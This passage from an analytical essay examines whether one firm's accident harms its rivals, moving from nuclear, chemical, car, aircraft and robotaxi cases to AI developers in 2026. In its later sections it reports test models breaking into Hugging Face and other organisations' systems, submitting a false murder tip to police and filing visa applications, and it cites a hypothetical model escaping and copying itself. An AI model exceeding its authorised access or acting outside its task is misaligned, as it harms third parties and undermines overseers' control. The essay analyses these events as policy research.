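Some American utilities belong to more than one of the Chernobyl groups. The industry lost about $7.3 billion in those three days, several times the roughly $1 billion cost of GPU's cleanup, but the average loss per company was only about $73 million.

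Other studies of Chernobyl also found that American utilities lost value, but their results differ on which lost most. In *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices*, Fields and Janjigian (1989) found that companies using nuclear power lost more value over the twenty days after the accident than other utilities did. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) found that companies with a small share of nuclear power did worse than those with a large one.

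Aktar thinks unfinished plants and trouble with regulators explain the puzzle. United Illuminating, one of the companies hit hardest, had only 8 percent nuclear capacity but was deeply involved in the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which could not open until its owners settled a dispute over evacuation plans. Two Kansas utilities whose new plant had started commercial operation the previous September gained. Investors seem to have been most afraid for companies that still needed something from the regulator.

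Chernobyl frightened the public too. In an ABC News poll that Aktar cites, 58 percent of respondents said the accident had made them more fearful of a similar one in the United States. Few people could say how an American reactor differed from a Soviet one.

In a preliminary study of many countries, Makarin and colleagues find that the growth of nuclear power slowed immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They say American nuclear power had grown quickly until then, despite Three Mile Island. But American plants that opened in the early 1980s had generally been ordered a decade earlier, so part of the later slowdown resulted from decisions utilities made before either accident.

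Their more original finding is about who encouraged the slowdown. After Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies gave more to members of Congress, and the recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more articles critical of nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to raise other public safety issues. These findings suggest that contagion can be stronger when competitors outside the industry profit from spreading the alarm, though they don't prove that the money or the sponsorship changed anyone's mind.

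After Fukushima, much of the harm to rivals depended on what their governments were likely to do. Three days after the earthquake, the German government said it would reconsider its nuclear policy, and Germany later closed half its nuclear plants. Ferstl and colleagues infer that investors in France and Germany expected a change of policy but that investors in the United States did not. The European evidence is limited because it comes from one French company and two German ones.

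The companies that gained were in other forms of energy. Shares in eight German alternative energy companies, most of them in solar power, rose by about 40 percent on average in the first week. They were small companies with volatile shares, and some of the rise later reversed. In the United States, alternative energy companies did not gain and nuclear companies did not clearly lose.

Japan's other nuclear utilities suffered a further blow on 13 April, when news came that the government might cap the liability of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, and ask the other utilities to cover part of the compensation. All of them lost value that day, but TEPCO did not. The other utilities had become hostages to TEPCO because they might have to help pay for its accident.

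### Chemicals and German cars

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American chemical company Union Carbide. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (1994), Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that 47 other American chemical companies, as a group, lost stock market value after the leak. Those that had already told investors more about their environmental affairs lost less, which Blacconiere and Patten take as a sign that investors thought these companies were better prepared for new regulation.

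That regulation came in 1986, when Congress required companies to report the toxic chemicals they held and released. The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that its American trade association adopted in 1988. Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but by less after the code was adopted.

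There is evidence that the code did not make companies safer. King and Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care were improving their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. If this result and the earlier one are both right, the code protected its members' share prices better than it protected the public. It may have given investors and regulators a way to see an accident as one company's failure, or made harsher laws less likely.

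Volkswagen harmed its rivals through fraud. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich, Ying Fan and colleagues studied the effect on other German carmakers in *Firms and Collective Reputation*. They compared American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart with those of non-German carmakers, and used a model of car demand to separate the reasons sales changed.

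The other German companies lost sales worth billions of dollars. Some drivers who would have bought a Volkswagen bought from them instead, and others turned against diesel, but damage to the reputation of German cars had the largest effect. Posts on social media also became more negative about the other German brands. Contagion was therefore stronger than the competitive effect, even though customers could switch easily.

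Buyers who distrusted all German diesels in 2015 were guessing, but their suspicion was somewhat reasonable. Regulators began checking other manufacturers' diesel cars within days of the Volkswagen scandal, and Mercedes-Benz's parent company later paid more than a billion dollars to settle American claims about its own diesel emissions.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, by contrast, regulators around the world grounded that model but let competing aircraft from Airbus, Boeing's main rival, keep flying. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

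Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. Airbus also won 768 orders in 2019 after cancellations, while Boeing's cancellations and other reductions exceeded its new orders by 87. These totals include sales that Airbus would have won anyway.

Even so, Airbus picked up only a small part of what Boeing lost. Its deliveries rose by 63 while Boeing's fell by 426, because its factories were near their limit and airlines faced a wait of years for a new aircraft. Airbus also suffered from contagion. In 2020 Congress tightened the process for certifying aircraft in response to Boeing, and a stricter process can slow any manufacturer that wants to sell in the United States.

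Evidence from self-driving cars is weaker, because most of the companies developing them were parts of much larger businesses, so their share prices are a poor measure of an accident's effect. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and Uber stopped testing elsewhere. Toyota and some other companies also paused their tests. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent the following spring.

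That looks like contagion, but it did not stop Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's chief executive said publicly that its cars could have handled the situation in Tempe, and the company began charging for rides around Phoenix that December. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. It's hard to say how much Waymo gained, because Uber was not yet selling self-driving rides to the public.

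By October 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was competing with Waymo for passengers in San Francisco. That month, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about twenty feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then halted its operations nationwide, and in late 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work.

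Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California let it expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. By August it was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week. Waymo was already growing before the Cruise accident, so these figures don't show how much the accident helped it. But Cruise, its nearest competitor in San Francisco, was gone, and no regulator had penalized Waymo for Cruise's mistake.

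### What decides whether rivals lose or gain

The table compares the cases on four points. The entries are simplified, especially on whether a cause was shared. On that question, people's beliefs often mattered more than the engineering.

| Case | Rivals' likely net result | Could customers switch to rivals? | Did the cause look shared? | Whom did regulators act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Loss | Hardly at all | Yes | All owners, some more than others |
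| Fukushima, in Japan | Loss | Hardly at all | Partly | All owners |
| Bhopal | Loss | Often | Yes | The industry |
| Volkswagen | Loss for German rivals | Easily | Partly | Volkswagen first, then others |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Gain for Airbus | Yes, but slowly | No | One model at first |
| Cruise | Probable gain for Waymo | Easily | No | One company |

Nuclear utilities were unusual because they could not take each other's customers. In 1979 an American household bought electricity from whichever utility served its area, so someone in Pennsylvania who had lost faith in GPU could not switch to a better-run nuclear operator in Illinois. The competitive effect among nuclear owners was therefore close to zero, and even mild contagion left them all worse off. This may be the most important reason they could cooperate after the accident, and it had little to do with how dangerous their technology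 was.

Even customers who can switch need to know which company is safer. Airlines employ engineers who could see that the 737 MAX's software had no counterpart in Airbus's aircraft. Ordinary car buyers couldn't test a BMW's emissions, so they relied on their opinion of German cars in general. Information can help a company distinguish itself from its rivals even when customers have little of it, as it did after Bhopal for chemical companies that had disclosed more to investors.

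An accident harms rivals less when people can trace its cause to one company, but experts and the public may trace it differently. Soviet and American reactors were engineered differently, but that did not prevent the losses after Chernobyl. Cruise's lack of candour may have helped Waymo, because the regulator could blame Cruise's conduct as well as the technology.

It also matters whether the accident hurts customers or bystanders. Trout argues that market forces already give companies a reason to avoid accidents that harm their customers, but do much less to prevent accidents that harm others. Passengers have a reason to avoid an unsafe aircraft, but the people living near a nuclear plant may not be its customers, and a robotaxi passenger may care less about pedestrians than about a cheap ride. Harmed bystanders can punish the company mainly through courts and governments, and a government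 may respond with rules for the whole industry.

The regulator's response can matter more than any other factor in whether an accident harms rivals. Suspending only the company that had the accident, as California did with Cruise, sends its customers to rivals and may turn their loss into a gain. Rivals lose too when the regulator stops licensing everyone, as the NRC did in 1979. After Fukushima, nuclear companies had large losses in countries where investors expected the government to act, but no clear loss in the United States, where investors did not expect action.

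## How a serious AI accident could reach every developer

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that a significant safety incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage. Anthropic said this could harm its business even if its own models were not at fault, which is close to the first premise of the hostage argument.

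Nobody can yet measure how much one developer's accident would hurt its rivals, because no AI accident has done harm on the scale of Three Mile Island or Bhopal. Judging by other industries, rivals would lose most if a government restricted all of them at once. The reactions of customers and investors are harder to predict, since an accident might put them off AI or send them to another developer.

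### What developers expect

Anthropic also told investors that other AI companies might not adopt safety measures like its own, leaving risks it could not fully remove by itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But a company selling shares has good reason to list every danger it can think of, since investors may sue over one it left out. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list runs to almost 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic thinks a rival's accident could hurt it, but not how likely or large it thinks the loss would be.

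Companies disclose so many risks that their omissions may be more revealing. SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public earlier in 2026, told investors that offensive output from its chatbot, Grok, might anger users and advertisers, but Gizmodo found no apparent mention of opposition to AI itself. OpenAI paused its plans for a listing in September.

Anthropic seems to expect both that an accident at one developer would hurt the others and that developers compete on safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a draft in which the company called secure AI "a collective responsibility" and said the market would reward it. If customers reward the safer company, an accident at a rival could bring Anthropic business. But the company also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear, so it isn't counting on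 that reward.

Executives are already preparing for public anger. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report from 9 October, describes how leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely one was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs exercises for such scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

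The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November elections and move quickly against AI after an accident. Some Democrats already want to pause advanced development or ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Politicians in both parties and some of the industry support requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. The companies are preparing mainly by briefing members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after the first catastrophe.

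This is only partial evidence that developers see themselves as mutual hostages. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) says that several companies are cooperating in the planning, but the Axios report does not say this. If they are planning separately, each may be preparing only for an accident of its own. Briefing Congress is the kind of protection Barnett and King described, which reduces an industry's losses without making it safer.

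### A law or a halt aimed at everyone

Legislators can extend the harm from one developer's accident to other developers by writing rules for a whole class of companies or models. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. An article on his office's website describes both the bill and Senator Mark Warner's proposal that the companies with the most powerful models submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before release.

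Under Lieu's bill, a developer whose models stayed under control might never face an intervention, while Warner's tests would delay every leading developer's products, even if the developer had a perfect record. But Warner made his proposal before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident didn't cause it. An accident may do more to help existing bills pass than to inspire new ones.

A halt to new models would resemble the NRC's licensing pause in 1979, which left most working reactors running. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic depends on frequent new models to increase customers' use and its revenue, so a halt would slow its growth even if it could keep selling its existing models. Yet a halt that bound everyone would hurt each developer less than a halt imposed on it alone, because no rival could release something better in the meantime. It could even benefit the leading company by keeping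 rivals from catching up.

Governments can also act against a single developer. In June 2026 the US government flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing without anyone bypassing their safeguards. If Anthropic was right, the government acted against only one of several developers with the same problem.

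For now, Congress is the less likely source of harm. Executives told Axios that AI regulation had no chance of passing before a catastrophe. Minor accidents may therefore lead to almost no new rules for rivals, while a single large one could lead to heavy regulation.

### Lost trust and Trout's argument

Political alarm about one AI company can quickly merge with alarm about the rest. On a Tuesday in September 2026, the safety researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by Wednesday afternoon politicians of both parties had taken up the warning. Washington was already unsettled by OpenAI's incident. The episode is an imperfect example of contagion, because a resignation is not an accident and Coxon had accused the developers collectively. But politicians were by then treating events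 at two companies as parts of one problem. Brookings notes that both liberals and conservatives have become more hesitant about some new technologies until they have a record of safety, so a backlash could cross party lines.

Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could make customers lose trust in every developer, because buyers usually know more about a company's or industry's reputation than about the quality of a particular product. Everyday chatbots are largely an exception, though he adds that most users know little about how companies use their personal data, and that some chatbots have reinforced users' delusions. For business customers, who find AI harder to judge, insurers and startups have begun to sell cover that also serves as evidence of a product's quality. These policies so far apply only to small and medium-sized accidents, so buyers can learn little from them about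 which developer is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

AI has had no such catastrophe, so Trout reasons from other industries. People flew less after fatal crashes and after the September 2001 attacks. He also points to the backlash against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Many experts think AI could have similarly rare and catastrophic accidents. Trout expects heavy publicity at a time when the public is already pessimistic about AI, and he cites a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 as evidence of that pessimism.

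He concludes that the industry as a whole would bear much of the loss. In the extreme case, it would shrink or collapse in another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in AI dry up. Consumers might then go without the technology's benefits for a generation.

The comparison with nuclear power is the weakest step in the argument. Nuclear utilities could not take each other's customers, whereas someone who distrusts one chatbot can easily switch to another. Air travel is a better comparison, and there the Boeing crashes ended up helping Airbus. We also can't infer from the public's general pessimism about AI whether people distinguish between developers. Even a very distrustful public might punish only the company at fault if it does distinguish between them, and a fairly trusting public could still turn against all of them if it doesn't.

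Citing a 1983 Washington Post opinion article, Trout also writes that other plant owners pressed GPU to settle its lawsuit over the Three Mile Island reactor. If that is right, the owners acted on their motive to end the trial.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the startups he lists as selling insurance for AI. He wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes, so his employer could gain if people accept his argument. He says the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

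### Business customers and insurers

Businesses increasingly use AI agents, which can write code and operate computers with little supervision. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says the failure of such an agent could affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. Liability would fall mainly on the developer responsible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its own models. Slower deployment could affect every developer, because a bank that sees an agent wreck another bank's records may stop using agents altogether.

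Some customers may limit their reliance on AI even before an accident. In September 2026, Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* told chief executives to plan for outcomes ranging from superintelligence in 2027 to a political movement to shut AI down. A company that takes the possibility of such a movement seriously has reason to avoid depending on any developer, however careful.

Even if customers didn't abandon AI, a moderate drop in demand could be expensive for developers. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic charges customers largely by how much they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent. If customers cut their use by 11 percent and none of Anthropic's costs fell, that profit would disappear, though the company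 could cut some of those costs. Over a year, the lost revenue would be about $7.4 billion, which is coincidentally close to the $7.5 billion threshold in the worked example.

Insurers could make customers more cautious by excluding AI from their policies, whichever developer supplied it. Customers could lose more from this than developers, who never had full cover for a catastrophe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to pay for one, and Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. A hospital that can no longer insure against an AI agent's mistakes may decide not to use the agent, even if the accident that frightened its insurer involved a different developer's model.

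### Investors and contracts between rivals

Investors would value every AI company lower if they took one accident as evidence of what governments would allow or what the technology could earn. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* suggests that a disappointing share sale by Anthropic could shake confidence in AI generally. In 2026, AI companies' shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A loss of confidence after an accident could spread between companies in the same way as one after a poor share sale.

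OpenAI's paused listing may be an example. Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*, infers that public alarm influenced the decision, which came within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But OpenAI also had its own incidents to worry about. Anthropic made its prospectus public six weeks later, so it evidently thought investors would still buy shares in an AI company.

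Developers may also be better able than nuclear utilities to survive a period when capital is expensive. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It could spend that for a while without raising more, whereas a utility had to keep borrowing to finish a reactor. A long slump would be more dangerous. The New Republic puts Anthropic's computing agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel, and Mills gives a total of $750 billion. Mills adds that if Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on others.

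Many of those agreements are with the owners of rival AI models, which gives those owners a direct stake in Anthropic's survival. The table combines figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and Mowshowitz with Boston 25 News' reporting on Anthropic's largest customers.

| Company | Computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy | Other link |
|---|---|---|
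| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Large customer of Anthropic |
| Google | $111 billion | Shareholder |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Shareholder |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Large customer of Anthropic |

Anthropic will pay SpaceX, xAI's owner, about $37 billion a year once SpaceX has delivered all the computing capacity. An accident that ruined Anthropic would therefore cost SpaceX one of its largest sources of income, even if xAI gained customers. SpaceX could rent the computers to somebody else, but not easily if the accident had reduced demand for AI everywhere.

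Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and owns shares in it, so it could lose money if Anthropic had a setback. In the Fortune report, the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe overlooks this when he says that a setback for the leading developer doesn't much hurt Amazon because Amazon is behind in the race to build the best models. He may be right about Amazon's own models. A rival with no Anthropic contracts or shares would have less to lose.

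A shared supplier spreads the harm from one developer's accident only if it then changes how it treats other developers. A cloud company might, for example, impose stricter terms on every developer whose models it runs. Depending on the same supplier is not enough to make developers mutual hostages. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic relies on chips from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. An earthquake in Taiwan could cause a shortage for every developer that uses the company's chips, but no developer would have caused it, and inspecting each other's safeguards wouldn't prevent it.

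One mistake by a shared contractor can also look like separate mistakes by several developers. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) traces incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to tests run with one outside company. The site is a weak source for such a serious claim. If the claim is right, the developers needed to inspect their contractor more than each other.

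### Why the harm might stop at one company

A government that considers AI vital may protect developers from the consequences of an accident. According to Trout, the accident must be large enough to force an emergency response, and officials must believe that the economy or national security depends on the industry. He thinks the worst risks meet the first condition, and that administrations of both parties have been moving towards the second. The government could bail out the developer, contain the damage at public expense, compensate the victims, or offer the developer contracts and cheap loans. PJ Media argues that America could manage a pause at most, because more than a trillion dollars has been invested in AI infrastructure and China is competing for the lead.

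Government help would weaken developers' reason to police each other well before it covered the whole loss. In the worked example, an accident costs the five developers $80 billion in total, and the precaution is worth its cost to them only if they would lose at least $50 billion. If the government covered more than three-eighths of their losses, or $30 billion, the precaution would no longer be worthwhile for them.

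However, a government can protect a technology without protecting the companies that sell it. According to Nolan, the political risks that Anthropic describes to investors include nationalization. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This shows that a government eager to use AI may still punish a leading supplier, although the cause was a political dispute rather than an accident. A government rescue might also help the developer at fault at its rivals' expense, as investors in Japan's other nuclear utilities feared after Fukushima.

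Customers might also respond to an accident by moving to whichever developer they think is safest, even if they are wrong. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic already courts business customers by stressing safety, so it would be the most obvious choice. But it could easily lose that advantage, because it has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The developer customers chose would also need enough computing power to serve them. Mills reports that Anthropic has underestimated its computing needs before, and a shortage could limit its gains much as full factories limited Airbus's.

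The kind of accident matters too. In one of Trout's examples, a coding agent introduces a bug into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The platform's owner could respond by buying a different agent. In another example, a model escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits serious crimes before anyone stops it. Its victims would be bystanders, who couldn't respond by switching developers because they aren't customers.

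Misuse raises a different doubt, because the public may blame the criminal rather than the developer of the model. Many experts also fear misuse most. In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI experts, when asked about their greatest fear, almost all named a deadly pathogen that someone had made with AI's help. It also described a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12 percent.

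A recent crime in South Korea suggests that blame may spread further than this objection assumes. According to the Axios report on the companies' planning, a hacker allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. The case involved models from at least two developers, and neither could deny a connection to it. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* retold the story as "rogue AI agents" reportedly hitting two banks, although its next sentence mentioned a human attacker. After a larger attack, the public may also blame rogue AI for what a person did.

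Finally, an accident could be so bad that commercial losses would no longer matter. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The financial incentive to prevent harm stops growing long before that point, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose no more from an accident that does $20 trillion of damage than from one that does $2 trillion. Fear of commercial loss therefore gives developers little more reason to prevent the worst accidents than to prevent ones that would only ruin the company.

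People who run these companies may fear the worst accidents for reasons other than commercial losses. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An executive who believes that could be killed by a rival's accident, and so has reason to want rivals inspected whatever happens to share prices. Executives who think the danger is imaginary lack that reason, so the hostage argument needs commercial losses to persuade them.

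## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to the developers

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies then faced lawsuits and a federal investigation. OpenAI shelved a new model and postponed its share offering, and the White House told every AI company to report such incidents. That order was the main burden on developers that had no incident of their own, and the White House named no penalty for ignoring it. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic kept rising, and in November Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record.

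These events partly test the hostage argument's first premise, that a serious accident at one developer would cause the others a large net loss. No incident caused mass harm, so we can learn at most how rivals fare after a minor accident. Three Mile Island also did little physical harm, but no AI incident of 2026 frightened the public as much as it did.

### The incidents

The best-known incident involved OpenAI. Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, recounts that models the company was testing compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic said a review of its own cybersecurity tests had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems.

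Developers also disclosed smaller incidents in the autumn. In September, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, without forbidding it to submit forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives.

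The same day, a State Department official said that another Anthropic model had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public form (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic says the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", and the accounts from the police and the State Department are consistent with that.

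| Incident | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Claude models gain access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Six cases of concerning behaviour by OpenAI's models | OpenAI, September |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip on 18 July | Anthropic, to the police on 7 October and publicly on 9 October |
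| An Anthropic model files one visa application in May and 19 in August | Anthropic, to the State Department on 8 October; an official then told Axios |

Meta and Google are on this list only tentatively, because the claim about them comes from Freedom Bunker, the weak source that blamed a shared testing contractor. Anthropic's own account supports a small part of that claim. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that its models broke in "from within or while interacting with a third-party evaluation environment", but the passage does not name the third party or mention other developers.

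If the four developers did share a contractor, one mistake could have brought all of them bad publicity at about the same time. Each company would have been harmed by its own incident, though the effect could easily be mistaken for contagion.

Even without a shared contractor, the overlap makes it hard to say which incident hurt which developer. An inquiry into Anthropic, for example, may be a response to its own breaches and not to OpenAI's. A developer with no incident of its own would provide better evidence about contagion. These accounts mention no incident at xAI, so what happened to xAI after July is more informative than what happened to Anthropic.

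OpenAI's disclosure may also have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, though the only evidence for this is the timing. If it did, OpenAI's incident hurt a rival by exposing faults the rival already had. Something similar happened to Mercedes-Benz when the Volkswagen scandal led regulators to check other companies' diesels.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the safety of AI systems. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. A spokesperson told Axios that the inquiry covered other AI companies as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Josephine Walker reports that it began before OpenAI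 disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, though the disclosure may have changed what the FTC looked for.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's unnamed source said that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, and marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify. So the first formal demands in an investigation of the whole industry went to the two developers that had disclosed incidents. This is closer to California's treatment of Cruise than to the NRC's licensing pause in 1979.

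The FTC also plans to send demands to what Curi's source called third-party AI organisations. If these include the companies that run tests for developers, the FTC may be able to find out whether a shared contractor was to blame.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, seems more inclined to punish individual developers than to regulate the whole industry. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he suggested holding developers liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. This would make each developer pay for its own accidents and would cost a careful rival little. Ferguson has also said that AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out. If he believes this, he has a reason to avoid imposing heavy rules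 on all developers.

In court, OpenAI has been the main target.

| Date | Who acted | Against whom | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | OpenAI | Inadequate safety measures; asks for a temporary injunction |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | Misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety |
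| By November | A coalition of advocacy organisations | Anthropic, with allegations about other developers | Knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm |

OpenAI says the suit over Hugging Face is "completely without merit". The eight states' complaint is about the public chatbot, so the states would probably have filed it even if no agent had ever broken out of a test.

Florida's request shows how bad news about two companies can hurt only one. The attorney general cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, but asked for an injunction against OpenAI alone. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes the advocacy coalition's suit, which makes allegations about several developers because it challenges what their models can do. A plaintiff who objects to the technology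 itself has no reason to target only one company. After a real catastrophe, developers could face many more suits of that kind.

### An order to every developer

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Some of these companies had had incidents, and at least one had not. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the commitments voluntary, and President Trump said the accord was "morally" binding. Earlier that month Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. Josephine Walker notes that the companies promised to do much what they were already doing. Signing therefore committed xAI to almost nothing new.

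Ten days later the administration took a harder line. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded to Anthropic's latest disclosures by telling all AI companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models at once and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force said in its statement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, says the visa applications prompted this action, the task force's first, and calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

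This is the best example of contagion in 2026, because one developer's incidents led directly to a demand on all the others. The demand placed little burden on them, because a developer with nothing to report has little to do and, as Curi and colleagues point out, the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that kept quiet. The statement also left the demand's legal basis unclear. The task force mentioned the memorandum of understanding that the companies had signed, which suggests it was partly relying on a voluntary promise to support a compulsory duty.

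Developers may even benefit from the order, since each could learn from the others' incidents. Victor values INPO most for spreading that kind of knowledge. But INPO keeps its ratings within the industry, whereas the task force told Anthropic to be fully open with the organisations affected and with the public. A developer that reports promptly may get bad publicity, while its rivals learn from the incident without getting any.

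Oddly, false entries in web forms produced a firmer response than the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials may react more strongly when a model interferes with the government's own systems, but that can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's agents had also hacked government websites, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The timing may matter more, since Trump had put Clayton in charge of the new task force only days before Anthropic came forward.

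More could follow. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on the task force's start in mid-October. If the 120 days run from then, they end in February 2027. According to Engadget, the task force seems more concerned with keeping America ahead in AI than with regulating it.

None of these measures is a law. In 1979 the NRC already licensed reactors, so it could stop new projects across the industry without waiting for Congress. No American agency licenses AI models. The administration could ask companies for promises, investigate them, or demand reports, but none of these would have stopped xAI or Google from releasing a product. Rivals lost little in 2026, and the lack of a licensing agency may explain that as much as the small amount of harm the incidents caused.

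### The model OpenAI withheld

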